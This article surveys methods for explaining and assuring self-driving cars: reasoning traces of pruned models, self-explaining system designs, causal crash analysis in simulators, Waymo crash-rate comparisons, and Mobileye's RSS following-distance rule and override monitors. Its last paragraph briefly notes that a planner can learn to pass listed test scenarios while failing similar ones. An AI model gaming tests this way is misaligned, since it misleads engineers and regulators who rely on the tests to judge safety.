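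Other pruning methods left the car driving well but did much worse on the questions. One called Týr-the-Pruner removed 24% of the parameters, and the closed-loop driving score was 0.786, slightly above the full model's 0.750. Its LingoQA score fell to 34.2, below the 37.6 a model would get by always answering "yes". The pruned model answered that there was no traffic light when shown a green one. A developer who checked only the driving could ship such a model without noticing that its statements about the road had become unreliable.

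Pruning to preserve the trace alone doesn't solve this. When Kim, Son and colleagues pruned a model this way, it still reproduced the original traces fairly well but scored only 30.2 on LingoQA. It could still write in the style of the original explanations, but had lost much of its understanding of the scene.

### Reasoning models on the road in late 2026

NVIDIA has tested Alpamayo-R1 in a vehicle on city streets. The company says the car got through complex traffic without human intervention, and shows the model writing a reasoning trace as the car stops for a red light, waits and then turns. It does not report the distance driven or the number of trips.

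Vision-language-action (VLA) models have also reached customers. The Chinese carmaker XPENG began the full rollout of its second-generation model on 22 September 2026 (Gasgoo, *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup with XOS 6.3.0*, 2026). On 30 November, Sia reported that XPENG was extending it to cars with Orin-X chips (*XPENG Introduces TuringPAI, Bringing Second-Generation VLA Models to Orin-X Chips*, 2026). These cars may not write out reasons before they act, however, because a VLA model can use a language backbone and output only a trajectory.

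Mercedes-Benz sells a city driving assistant that it developed with NVIDIA. *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin* (La Rocco, October 2026) reported that the assistant had launched in China and North America and would come to Stuttgart and Munich at the end of the year. It is a Level 2 system, so the driver must supervise it at all times. NVIDIA's involvement doesn't mean that it uses Alpamayo, but *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA Plot Level 4 Robolimousines* (Zurvas, 2026) reported that the two companies agreed on 16 October to combine Alpamayo with Halos, NVIDIA's safety software, in future vehicles. They are aiming for Level 4, at which the car drives itself within set conditions and needs nobody ready to take over. If the safety software in such a car overrode the model's trajectory, the reasoning trace would explain a manoeuvre that the car never made.

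## The case for explaining the whole vehicle in its surroundings

Several things besides the decision model can determine what a car does, including safety software that overrides the planner. In one road test with a cyclist, a backup system stopped the car, so even a perfect account of the planner would not have explained the stop. Tyres can also slide, brake commands can arrive late, and a roadside controller can order the car to wait. A passenger who asks why the car stopped wants to know the reason regardless of which computer was responsible.

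Concept layers, heat maps and reasoning traces rest on the assumption that the cause lies in the network they describe. If the cause lies elsewhere, they still produce an answer, often a sensible one, with no sign that it is wrong. The alternative is to start from the behaviour of the whole vehicle and work inwards.

Gilpin's MIT slides, *Self-Explanation and Self-Driving*, sketched what such an account could draw on. A program picked out events such as braking from a simulated log of the CAN bus, the shared line over which a car's electronic units exchange messages. It then used models of the car's mechanics and physics to explain these events. From a drop in the force on the rear wheels, it inferred that they had lost traction, and it found that the accelerometer readings were consistent with this. Another program checked the perception software's reports. It rejected "a mailbox crossing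 the street" because mailboxes don't move on their own, but accepted the same report when the weather sensor indicated a hurricane. These checks depended on what common knowledge the program had, and it also classified a penguin eating food as unreasonable, because penguins live in Antarctica and food is in the refrigerator.

### Monitor, analyse, build, explain

*Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)*, edited by Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel (2019), reports on a January 2019 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany about how cyber-physical systems could explain themselves. One working group defined an explanation as something that makes a typical member of a target group understand the thing in question. Their example is a navigation system that directs a driver off the motorway and back onto it at the next junction. The log of traffic messages, which mentions an accident,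 explains the detour to an engineer, but a driver needs the same information shown as a symbol on the map.

Another group at the seminar worked on a general design, which Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems*, call MAB-EX, for monitor, analyse, build and explain. They adapted it from a loop that IBM had proposed for software that adjusts itself. It has four phases:

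1. Monitor: record sensor data, the controller's commands and perhaps the user's reactions.
2. Analyse: decide whether anything needs explaining.
3. Build: find the likely causes with an explanation model.
4. Explain: put the result into a form that suits the listener.

A person can trigger an explanation by asking a question such as "Why are we leaving the highway?" The system can also trigger one when it detects that its behaviour differs from what it has done before, for instance through odd sensor readings or a run of contradictory commands. It should then also check whether the change was expected, perhaps because the user asked for it.

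An explanation model describes the system's behaviour by linking events to the reactions they cause. It might be a tree of possible reasons, or a program that can be run forward to answer questions such as "What happens if...?" Engineers can write it by hand, derive it from the system's requirements or have software learn it from observations. Its output is still in an intermediate format. A separate recipient model describes what the listener knows and prefers, including how much detail to give and whether to use text, pictures or speech. Both models can learn. A car can't immediately explain an emergency manoeuvre in freak weather that its explanation model doesn't cover, but an expert or a learning program can add the case for next time.

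In the driving example, roadworks leave room for only one car. Approaching cars register with an obstacle controller, which tells each one to pass or stop. One driver has to stop even though the roadworks are on the opposite side and the road ahead looks clear. The car must wait because another car is already coming through from the other end and an emergency vehicle has registered behind that car. The driver may not be able to see either vehicle, and no analysis of the waiting car's own software would reveal them.

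Blumreiter and colleagues sketch two ways to build this answer. One is a hand-made tree with "vehicle stops" at the root and possible reasons on its branches, each with a condition the program can check and a sentence it can print. The tree is easy to add to an existing car but covers only the reasons someone foresaw. The other uses short executable rules, such as "if a priority vehicle has registered, other cars may not enter", with a reason attached to each. When the driver asks why a priority vehicle is registered, the program searches backward through its past states for the event that made the condition true, in this case the ambulance's registration.

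The same rules can also serve as the code that runs the system. The reasons are then attached to the steps that produced the decision, much as in a planner with a concept layer. Rules that exist only in the explanation layer are a separate description of the system and may be wrong about it. A neural planner, the part of the car that most needs explaining, contains no such rules to annotate, so explanations of it have to rely on the weaker option of a separate description.

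### Requirements and progress in 2026

*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) turns these ideas into requirements. It separates the system that explains from the system being explained, so a traffic management centre can explain a car's change of route. It requires that explanations can come before, during or after the event and can cover one decision or the system in general. It also tightens the definition of an explanation, which must consist of "provably correct" information and measurably improve the listener's understanding.

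Leue and colleagues want explanations that follow from provably correct models of the system and its context, though they concede that a completely correct model of the context is a problem. Requiring such proof would exclude nearly every explanation that current neural planners could offer. In *On the Origins of Self-Explainability in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Akbari and Drechsler compare explanations from hand-built models, which are reliable unless the model is incomplete or wrong, with those learned from data, which adapt better but are fragile in rare cases. Both weaknesses matter for crashes, which are rare and often involve situations that no designer put in the model.

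Few working self-explaining systems exist. In *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems*, Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde (2026) reviewed 105 studies and found 24 that fit their definition of self-explanation. They propose a scale from 0 (no explanation) to 5 (the system can explain all its past, future and hypothetical behaviour to everyone concerned). No system built so far exceeds level 2, at which a system recognises for itself that its behaviour needs explaining and provides the explanation. MAB-EX would reach level 4, at which explanations adapt to the listener's questions, but only in theory. The reviewers also found no agreed standard for evaluating such systems.

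### What counts as the cause of one crash

MAB-EX does not specify how to find causes that nobody has written into a model. In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) propose finding them by running the car again in simulation with parts of its surroundings removed.

They borrow the theory of actual causality, which deals with what caused a particular past event, as opposed to what tends to cause events of that kind. The simplest test of causation is whether the outcome would have happened without the suspected cause, but this fails when there is a backup. Suppose two arsonists each drop a match in a dry forest, and either match is enough to start the fire. The fire would have happened even if one of them had stayed home, so by this test neither is a cause. The theory of actual causality fixes this by allowing suitable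 changes to the other facts. If the second match is removed, the fire depends on the first, so the first is an actual cause. The same reasoning applies to the second.

To use this on a machine, the researchers give each removable input a neutral value, one that cancels or minimises its effect. For a pixel in a photograph, this might be black. For an obstacle on a track, it is absence. Let N be the full set of obstacles and C(S) the result of a simulation in which only the obstacles in S are present. A set S is a sufficient explanation if

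C(S) = C(N)

and no smaller part of S gives the same result. These obstacles are enough to reproduce the crash by themselves, and none of them is superfluous.

The degree of responsibility measures how much an obstacle matters. It is 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest set containing the obstacle such that removing the whole set changes the outcome but removing only part of it does not. If no such set exists, the responsibility is 0. Each arsonist has a responsibility of 1/2, because preventing the fire means stopping both. This definition comes from a follow-up paper of October 2026. The original wording requires that changing any one member of the set alter the outcome, which would exclude the arsonists, but the original algorithm already uses sets as the later paper defines them.

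### How a vehicle differs from an image classifier

Researchers had applied this method in practice only to classifiers, where it finds the smallest set of pixels that still makes a network classify an image as, for example, a cat. Elimelech and colleagues argue that it gives wrong explanations for a vehicle unless it accounts for several differences between vehicles and classifiers.

A classifier's inputs are all of one kind, but a vehicle's surroundings include both things that can be removed, such as obstacles, and things that can't, such as the track's shape and width. The researchers call the removable things elements and the rest parameters. They hold the parameters at their original values because an obstacle's position has meaning only in relation to the track. This makes the track an unstated part of every explanation. They add that a crash on a different track would arguably be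 a different crash. Each crash also needs its own causal model, because the number of elements varies between scenes, whereas a classifier's images have a fixed number of pixels.

Unlike a classifier, which receives its whole input at once, a car observes its surroundings gradually. An obstacle can affect the driving only by changing something the car senses, so one that the car never observed cannot have caused the crash. Explanations may therefore include only observed obstacles, and the simulator has to record which obstacles the car observed. The unobserved obstacles must still stay in the simulation, because if the program removes an early obstacle, the car may drive on and hit one it never reached before, which would rule out a candidate explanation. A fuller model would represent the order of events, but it would require much more computation.

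A car's outputs are also harder to compare than a classifier's. A classifier picks from a short list of answers, so it's obvious whether two answers are the same. A car's run produces a continuous trajectory and a verdict of success or failure. Grouping runs by verdict lumps together crashes in different places. Grouping them by exact trajectory would make every run count as different, because moving anything alters the trajectory slightly. The user has to choose a grouping in between, and the researchers sort crashes by the obstacle the car hits.

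### Three obstacles on a street

An invented case shows the method at work. A car drives down a street with a traffic cone, then a parked van, then a builder's skip. It passes the cone, swings out around the van and hits the skip. Three obstacles form eight sets, and the simulator runs each of them:

| Obstacles present | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Reaches the end |
| Cone | Reaches the end |
| Van | Clips the van |
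| Skip | Reaches the end |
| Cone and van | Reaches the end |
| Cone and skip | Reaches the end |
| Van and skip | Hits the skip |
| Cone, van and skip | Hits the skip |

The van and the skip are the smallest set of objects that still produces the crash. The cone is irrelevant, and the skip alone is harmless because the car would not swing out towards it without the van.

If the program had counted every collision as the same failure, it would have given the parked van as the whole explanation, because the van alone is enough to lead to a collision. But that collision is a different accident, in which the car drives around the van too fast on an otherwise empty street. An engineer who received this explanation would work on how closely the car passes parked vehicles and might never look at what it does after moving out to pass them.

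The van and the skip each have a responsibility of 1, since removing either one from the full scene prevents the crash. The cone's responsibility is 0.

### Searching the sets

Like the table, Elimelech and colleagues' exhaustive algorithm simulates every set of observed obstacles and returns the smallest one that reproduces the same type of crash. This always gives the right answer, but each additional obstacle doubles the number of simulations.

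Their heuristic algorithm first estimates which obstacles matter. It removes random groups of them in, say, 200 simulations, notes the groups whose removal changed the outcome, discards any that contain a smaller group with the same effect, and scores the remaining obstacles by responsibility. Then it starts from an empty track and adds obstacles in order of score until the original crash recurs. On the invented street, it would rank the van and the skip above the cone and reproduce the crash by the second attempt. In harder cases the set will include unnecessary obstacles, so an optional last step searches exhaustively within it for a smaller set.

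The researchers tested both on 32 crashes in LiteRacer, a simple simulator in which a neural network steers a car with a laser scanner along an obstructed track. The table gives the median number of simulation runs, including those used for sampling:

| Obstacles on the track | Exhaustive | Heuristic, 200 samples, no last step | Heuristic, 100 samples, with last step | Heuristic, 200 samples, with last step |
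|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 205 | 137 | 237 |
| 9 | 192 | 206 | 177 | 342 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 207 | 621 | 335 |
| 15 | 1,152 | 207 | 1,261 | 399 |

Without the last step, the heuristic takes little effort but is imprecise. With 15 obstacles, it returned a median of 7.5 obstacles when three were enough. Adding the last step let it find a smallest set in every case. The paper concludes that this version takes less effort than exhaustive search, but that holds only for the more crowded tracks. With six obstacles, exhaustive search takes far less effort. Even with 15 obstacles, the heuristic was slightly slower than exhaustive search when it used only 100 samples, because its ranking was poor.

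### From reproducing a crash to avoiding it

A sufficient explanation helps an engineer reproduce a crash and, by varying everything else on the track, generate more crashes of the same kind to study. It doesn't show how to prevent the crash. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to make the car hit obstacle 6. Removing only obstacle 3 doesn't prevent the crash, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough to cause it. If obstacles 5 and 6 stay in place, preventing the crash requires removing both 1 and 3.

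They call a group of objects a necessary explanation if removing the whole group from the full scene changes the outcome but removing only some of its members does not. The example also shows a weakness in simpler tests. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) removes objects from a simulated scene one at a time and measures each object's causal relevance by the resulting change in a planner's driving. Here, that test would find that neither obstacle 1 nor obstacle 3 affects the crash.

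Yaacov and colleagues tried their search on 1,500 crashes with 15 to 19 obstacles, in LiteRacer and in a more realistic simulator called MetaDrive. They didn't let the program remove the obstacle the car hit, since that answer is always available but uninteresting. Ranking by responsibility reduced the number of runs by between 5% and 78% compared with exhaustive search, with smaller reductions in MetaDrive. They then used the necessary sets to look for a slightly altered scene in which the car avoids the crash. In LiteRacer, both this method and moving obstacles at random always worked, but the method's altered scenes stayed closer to the original. In MetaDrive, the method also succeeded more often than random search and an earlier technique, though not every time.

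### What an empty street leaves out

All these results describe behavior in a simulator. The method treats the car's controller as a black box, but the simulator has to reproduce everything around it. Elimelech and colleagues assume that the same scene always leads to the same trajectory. In a real car, the delay before a brake command arrives can vary, and a simulator that omits this delay may fail to reproduce the crash. Worse, it may produce a similar crash for a different reason, and the search would then yield an explanation of that crash instead of the real one.

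The obstacles in these tests also stand still, and the causal model assumes that removing one does not affect the others. Road users, however, move and react to one another. If a cyclist swings out to pass a parked van and the program deletes the van, the cyclist should ride straight on. A simulator that replays the cyclist's recorded path would still make the cyclist swerve, so the program might wrongly conclude that the van did not influence the automated vehicle's decision.

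The choice of neutral values determines which causes the method can find. A wet road has no obvious neutral state, so it becomes a parameter, and the search never identifies it as a cause, even if the car would have stopped in time on a dry road. Engineers could choose "dry" as the neutral value, or "daylight" for a crash at night, but each choice assumes something about what is normal. Even with a pedestrian, the result can depend on whether engineers replace the person with an empty road or with someone waiting at the kerb.

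A related limit, which is harder to reconcile with the argument for this whole approach, is that the search removes only obstacles. The simulation runs the complete loop of sensing, deciding and moving, so a fault in any part can contribute to the crash. The search can show that the van and the skip were enough to cause the crash, but not whether the scanner missed the skip, the network misjudged the gap or the steering responded too slowly. To separate these, an engineer would have to treat the components as removable too, for instance by replacing the scanner's readings with perfect ones and rerunning the crash. The theory allows this, but neither paper includes such a test.

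Search time matters less to an engineer investigating a crash than to a passenger who wants an explanation during the ride. Yaacov and colleagues report that 400 runs mostly took between 7 and 20 minutes, which is too long for a passenger to wait. A busy junction with dozens of moving objects would take much longer, especially in a detailed simulator.

### Planners that predict other drivers

In traffic, a car's manoeuvre often depends on a prediction of what another road user will do. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents CEMA, a system for explaining such decisions. The paper applies CEMA to IGP2, a planner that infers where other vehicles are heading, simulates possible futures and chooses its manoeuvres accordingly.

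In one scene, a vehicle cuts in front of the automated car and slows down, and the automated car changes lanes. To explain this, CEMA goes back to a moment before the lane change and simulates 100 ways in which the traffic could have developed from there. The car changes lanes in some of them and not in others. For each of the planner's aims, such as a short journey or the absence of collisions, CEMA calculates

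effect = (average with the lane change) − (average without it)

Suppose the car takes an average of 20 seconds to reach its goal in simulations with a lane change and 26 seconds in those without one. The effect is −6 seconds, and if this is the largest effect, CEMA explains that the lane change saves time. To find causes in other vehicles' behaviour, CEMA fits a simple statistical model that predicts the lane change from what those vehicles do. In this scene, the main cause is that the vehicle in front slows down. When asked why that vehicle slows down, CEMA explains that it is about to turn right.

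CEMA's answers agreed with those of experts in four scenarios. It still found the main causes when the researchers put 20 vehicles on the road, most of them irrelevant, and when they made the predictions of other drivers less accurate. But it looks for factors that vary with the manoeuvre across simulations, instead of changing one factor at a time. If the vehicle ahead always slows down before it turns, we can't tell from the statistics whether the planner responded to the slowing or the coming turn.

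The terms used to describe causes also limit what such systems can find. CEMA's predecessor described other vehicles only by broad manoeuvres such as "change right" or "continue". *A Human-Centric Method for Generating Causal Explanations in Natural Language* (2022) notes that this can hide important differences between simulations. In one imagined collision, the more relevant cause was the other vehicle's unexpected lane change, but the system gave the same causes as for runs without a collision. A later system uses a language model to select what to simulate, over at most ten rounds of queries, before writing the explanation. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (2025) reports that this raised the perceived correctness of the explanations by 7.67% to 17.83%, depending on the model. Small language models copied text from their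 instructions instead of generating useful queries.

Gyevnar and colleagues asked 54 participants to explain the car's behaviour in their own words, then asked another 200 to rate CEMA's explanations alongside the best human ones. The raters scored CEMA's at least as highly, and slightly higher when they didn't know which explanations came from a machine. These ratings measure plausibility, so the evidence that CEMA finds the right causes has to come from the comparison with experts.

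People may also prefer a different kind of explanation from the one that crash analysis produces. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024) had 382 participants rate human-written explanations of 14 driving scenes. Explanations of what the car was trying to achieve, or of what influenced it, scored a little better than descriptions of how a different scene would have changed its actions. "Without the van, the car would not have hit the skip" is an explanation of the lower-rated kind. The best predictor of a high rating was whether people thought the explanation addressed the car's goals. An engineer looking for a repair may still need the sentence about the van, so a MAB-EX system could give that sentence to the engineer and tell the passenger what the car was trying to do.

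Trust hardly changed in either study. In the CEMA study, it was slightly higher among people who had read explanations, but they had read human and CEMA explanations together, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of CEMA's. Overall trust remained low. Several participants said they would rather the car drove cautiously than took a risk to save time, and CEMA's usual justification for a manoeuvre was that it saved time.

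## The case for testing and safety limits without explanation

Explaining a single crash can take hundreds of simulation runs, and the explanation applies only to that crash. A regulator who wants to know whether a fleet is dangerous can count its crashes instead. On this view, what matters is how often the vehicle causes harm, which people can measure and engineers can limit without knowing why a network chose a particular trajectory. Examiners test human drivers in much the same way, by watching them drive in traffic without studying how their brains work.

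Jonathan Adkins heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents US state road safety offices. In July 2026, he said that driverless technologies should be "judged by consistent data collected over millions of miles", not by one viral video or isolated incident, according to Smart Cities Dive. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, argues in *Implementing the RSS Model* that a car that follows the company's safety rules will never cause an accident, whatever "driving policy" (Mobileye's term for the decision model) it uses. Adkins and Mobileye don't claim that explanations are useless, but neither makes safety depend on them.

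### Crashes per million miles

The most recent independent comparison of a driverless fleet with human drivers is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund. It covers Waymo's robotaxis in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. Excluding motorways, the robotaxis drove about 50 million miles with nobody at the wheel, and human drivers drove about 222 billion miles in the same areas.

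Until mid-2025 the US road safety agency, NHTSA, required operators of automated vehicles to report almost any physical contact, while human drivers often fail to report even crashes that injure someone. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the operators' descriptions of 736 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, including 64 that involved a driverless Waymo vehicle.

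That makes 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. A ratio below 1 in this table means that Waymo had fewer crashes per mile:

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Ratio to human rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11–0.32 |
| Side or angled impact | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26–0.59 |
| Waymo hits the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
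| Another vehicle hits Waymo from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| Only one vehicle involved | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06–0.40 |
| Cyclist involved | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |

The overall result is far too strong to be chance. The cyclist result is compatible with anything from 62% fewer crashes to nearly four times as many.

Waymo has driven much further since then. Its latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles, and by June 2026 the company's total had reached 271.3 million. Over those 271.3 million miles, Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. It counts 9 crashes that injured cyclists, compared with 65 expected at the human rate. The 95% figure is based on about 3 crashes, compared with 58 expected. Even if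 the human rate is exactly right, a count that small is compatible with a reduction of about 85% to 99%.

The injury crash rate for human drivers is an estimate, which Waymo raises to account for unreported injuries and for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For San Francisco this gives 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo also counts more of its own crashes as injury crashes than they do, and the two overall reductions are almost equal, at 82% and 81%. Waymo's cars therefore seem to have a lower injury crash rate than human drivers, but a critic could reasonably dispute the size of the reduction.

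Some of the benefit also comes from empty cars. Nearly half of the Waymo vehicles in the 64 crashes had nobody inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined driverless vehicles from all the companies that report to NHTSA and found that their more serious crashes were less likely to injure anyone than human drivers' crashes, with empty vehicles accounting for about 42% of the difference. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag inflated also fell by 82%.

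Few companies other than Waymo publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate crash rates for most of the others. Jang instead compared the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage. For every 100 times another vehicle rear-ended a driverless one, a driverless vehicle rear-ended another about 12 times (interval 5 to 23). For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes involving a turn across another vehicle's path also made up a smaller share of crashes than they do for human drivers. The comparison shows that driverless vehicles have a different mix of crashes, but it does not show whether a given company's vehicles crash less often.

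Teoh and colleagues add that beating the human average doesn't make a vehicle "safe", because that average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers.

### A minimum following distance

A formal safety limit forbids certain dangerous decisions in advance, whereas crash counts become available only after people have been hurt. The best known limit is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed at Mobileye and described in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They point out that a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it, so RSS aims only to ensure that the car never causes a crash. It turns five common-sense rules, including "Do not hit someone from behind" and "Right-of-way is given, not taken", into formulas. Because the definition is, in their words, "agnostic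 to the manner in which it is implemented", it can apply to a neural planner as well as to hand-written rules.

For a car following another in the same lane, the smallest safe gap is

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f. The response time ρ is how long the rear car takes to start braking after the front car does. The formula assumes the worst during that time, namely that the rear car is accelerating at its maximum rate, a. It then brakes at b_min, the weakest braking that the rule allows it. The front car brakes at b_max, the hardest braking that the rear car has to expect.

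Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.89 m/s. Let ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 5 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car travels 6.94 metres at its original speed and another 0.25 metres because it is accelerating. It is then moving at 14.89 m/s and needs 22.17 metres to stop. The front car stops in 12.06 metres. The minimum gap is 6.94 + 0.25 + 22.17 − 12.06, or 17.3 metres.

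Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Assumption | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| As above | 17.3 m |
| The rear car responds in 0.1 s | 9.2 m |
| The rear car responds in 1 s | 28.1 m |
| The front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 19.7 m |
| The rear car can brake at only 4 m/s² | 22.8 m |
| The front car can stop instantly | 29.4 m |

When the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car must carry out what RSS calls the proper response. It may do anything during the response time except accelerate faster than a, and must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops first, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe. The proof that this works starts with a safe gap, where there is no collision. At the moment the gap becomes unsafe, the car still has just enough room for the worst case, so the proper response either restores a safe gap or stops the car without a collision.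 The same reasoning applies the next time the gap becomes unsafe. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives formal proofs for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars approaching each other.

The response time allows for delays that could make a correct braking command arrive too late. According to *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), no real car could follow the rule without it. The guarantee holds only if the assumed values are right. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, a gap of 17.3 metres may be 2.4 metres too short. Assuming that every car can stop instantly would remove this risk, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say traffic could not then flow normally. They want regulators to choose the values because the choice depends partly on how much risk people will accept.

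### A monitor that can override the planner

Engineers can build such a limit into a monitor, a separate program that checks the planner's commands before they reach the brakes. RSS makes this fairly simple, because the car can work out a limit for each other vehicle separately and then obey the strictest one:

command = min( planner's acceleration, limit 1, limit 2, ... )

Suppose the planner commands an acceleration of 0.5 m/s² while following a van at 50 km/h with a gap of 15 metres. The minimum gap is 17.3 metres, so once the response time is over, the monitor replaces the planner's command with braking at 5 m/s². This requires no information about whether the planner failed to detect the van, misestimated its speed or learned from drivers who follow too closely.

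The monitor overrode the planner because the gap was 15 metres and the rule required 17.3. That explanation is complete, and it is faithful because the monitor used nothing else. So this approach still involves explanation, but of the limit rather than the planner. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write, "If an autonomous vehicle kills someone, we need to know the reason." They describe RSS as interpretable and criticise systems developed from data alone partly for lacking explanations.

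A monitor also depends on what the sensors report. If the perception network places the van at 20 metres when it is at 15, the monitor will approve a command it should have blocked. Mobileye addresses this by using at least two sensing systems that work independently. If each misses a danger once in about 30,000 hours, and their errors are unrelated, both will miss one in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Developers can then test each system on around 100,000 hours of recordings, which is feasible, instead of testing the pair for a billion hours. But low sun or heavy spray may affect both systems together, which would make simultaneous misses much more common. Wang, Li and Zhao (2026), in *Recent Advances in Autonomous Driving Safety*, also list redundant sensors and formal verification among the main protections for vehicles with separate perception and planning modules.

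Braking can cause harm too. A monitor that reacts to vehicles that aren't there will stop the car abruptly in traffic, and someone may run into it. Teoh and colleagues estimate that other vehicles hit Waymo's from behind at 0.60 times the rate for human drivers, so there is no sign that this happens unusually often to Waymo. A more sensitive monitor could get the car hit more often while still obeying the following-distance rule.

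### How many miles without a death

No crash in Teoh and colleagues' Waymo data killed anyone, but this is limited evidence that the vehicles are safer than human drivers. Human drivers on the same roads would be involved in about 1.1 fatal crashes per 50 million miles, so an equally dangerous fleet would have a one-in-three chance of being involved in none over that distance.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how far a fleet would have to go. Let R be the probability of driving one mile without a death. The probability of driving n miles without one is Rⁿ. To be 95% confident that the fleet is no worse than human drivers, n has to be large enough that a fleet with the human rate would get that far without a death only 5% of the time:

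Rⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(R)

At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the probability R of driving a mile without a death is 0.9999999891. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars are at least this safe, they would have to drive n miles without a death, where n is the natural logarithm of 0.05 (−2.996) divided by that of R (−0.0000000109), or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

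This is the smallest possible answer, because it assumes that nobody dies. The same method gives larger distances if someone does:

| Deaths during the test | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |

Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think the public will demand automated vehicles a thousand times safer than human drivers, and estimate that showing this would take 30 billion miles.

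Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not drive this far before putting vehicles on sale. Waymo is now within 4 million miles of their lowest figure, but it drove those miles while carrying passengers, so the public took part in the test. The company does not yet report deaths separately because it considers the distance too short for a significant result.

The target also depends on which drivers the fleet has to match. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the US rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025, down from 1.19 the year before. These national figures include motorways and country roads. On the city streets in the IIHS study, human drivers were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. That rate is higher partly because a crash between two cars counts once for each car. A fleet would need only about 136 million miles without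 a fatal crash to show that it matches that rate.

A quicker method is to count all crashes, as Peter Bishop of the safety consultancy Adelard suggested when the RAND report appeared. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* (Bishop, 2016) argues that seat belts and airbags will still prevent deaths in driverless cars, and that a million miles would be enough to compare crash rates. This works if the same proportion of crashes is fatal for driverless cars and human drivers. Jang's results cast doubt on that, because the two have different kinds of crashes. The proportion may be smaller for driverless cars, but counting minor crashes can't establish that.

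### What a software update does to the evidence

All these calculations assume that the vehicle stays the same. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that if a developer changes one line of the planning code after 30 billion miles of testing, the testing must start again, because nobody can know whether the change has introduced a new failure.

In practice, the effect depends on which harm is in question. The table assumes a fleet that drives 5 million miles a week on a new release. It uses Waymo's human benchmarks for injuries and RAND's figure for deaths, and gives the shortest time in which a spotless record could show, with 95% confidence, that the release is no worse than human drivers:

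| Harm | Human rate per million miles | Miles with no such event | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | about a day |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | about 3 weeks |
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million | 55 weeks |

The operator of a large fleet can quickly detect that an update has made its cars crash as often as human drivers do. Detecting that a release is twice as dangerous as the last one, but still safer than a human driver, would take far longer. Waymo has had about one crash with a serious injury or death per 90 million miles, so if that rate doubled, its fleet would have one more such crash every 18 weeks.

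Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases, since splitting them by release would leave too little data for each. The pooled data are good evidence that its programme has reduced crashes so far, but weaker evidence about the version on the road today, which Waymo approves by other means, including a formal safety case.

### Situations that nobody tested

A developer can also test a release in simulation before anyone rides in it. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that generates ordinary traffic instead of running a fixed list of scenarios. In about 6,000 runs, the planner of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, crashed about once every 240 miles, some 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. The planner had perfect information about its surroundings, so perception errors did not cause the crashes. The crash rate was enough to show that the planner wasn't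 ready for the road, without an explanation of how it made decisions.

Simulation is much better at exposing a bad planner than at certifying a good one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues imagine a simulator that predicts one planner's crash rate perfectly, until developers replace that planner with one that very occasionally does something odd that confuses human drivers. The simulator's virtual drivers have never had to react to this behavior, so the simulator may miss the resulting crashes. Lists of test scenarios are similarly limited, because a planner can learn to pass the listed scenarios and still fail on others that look much the same.

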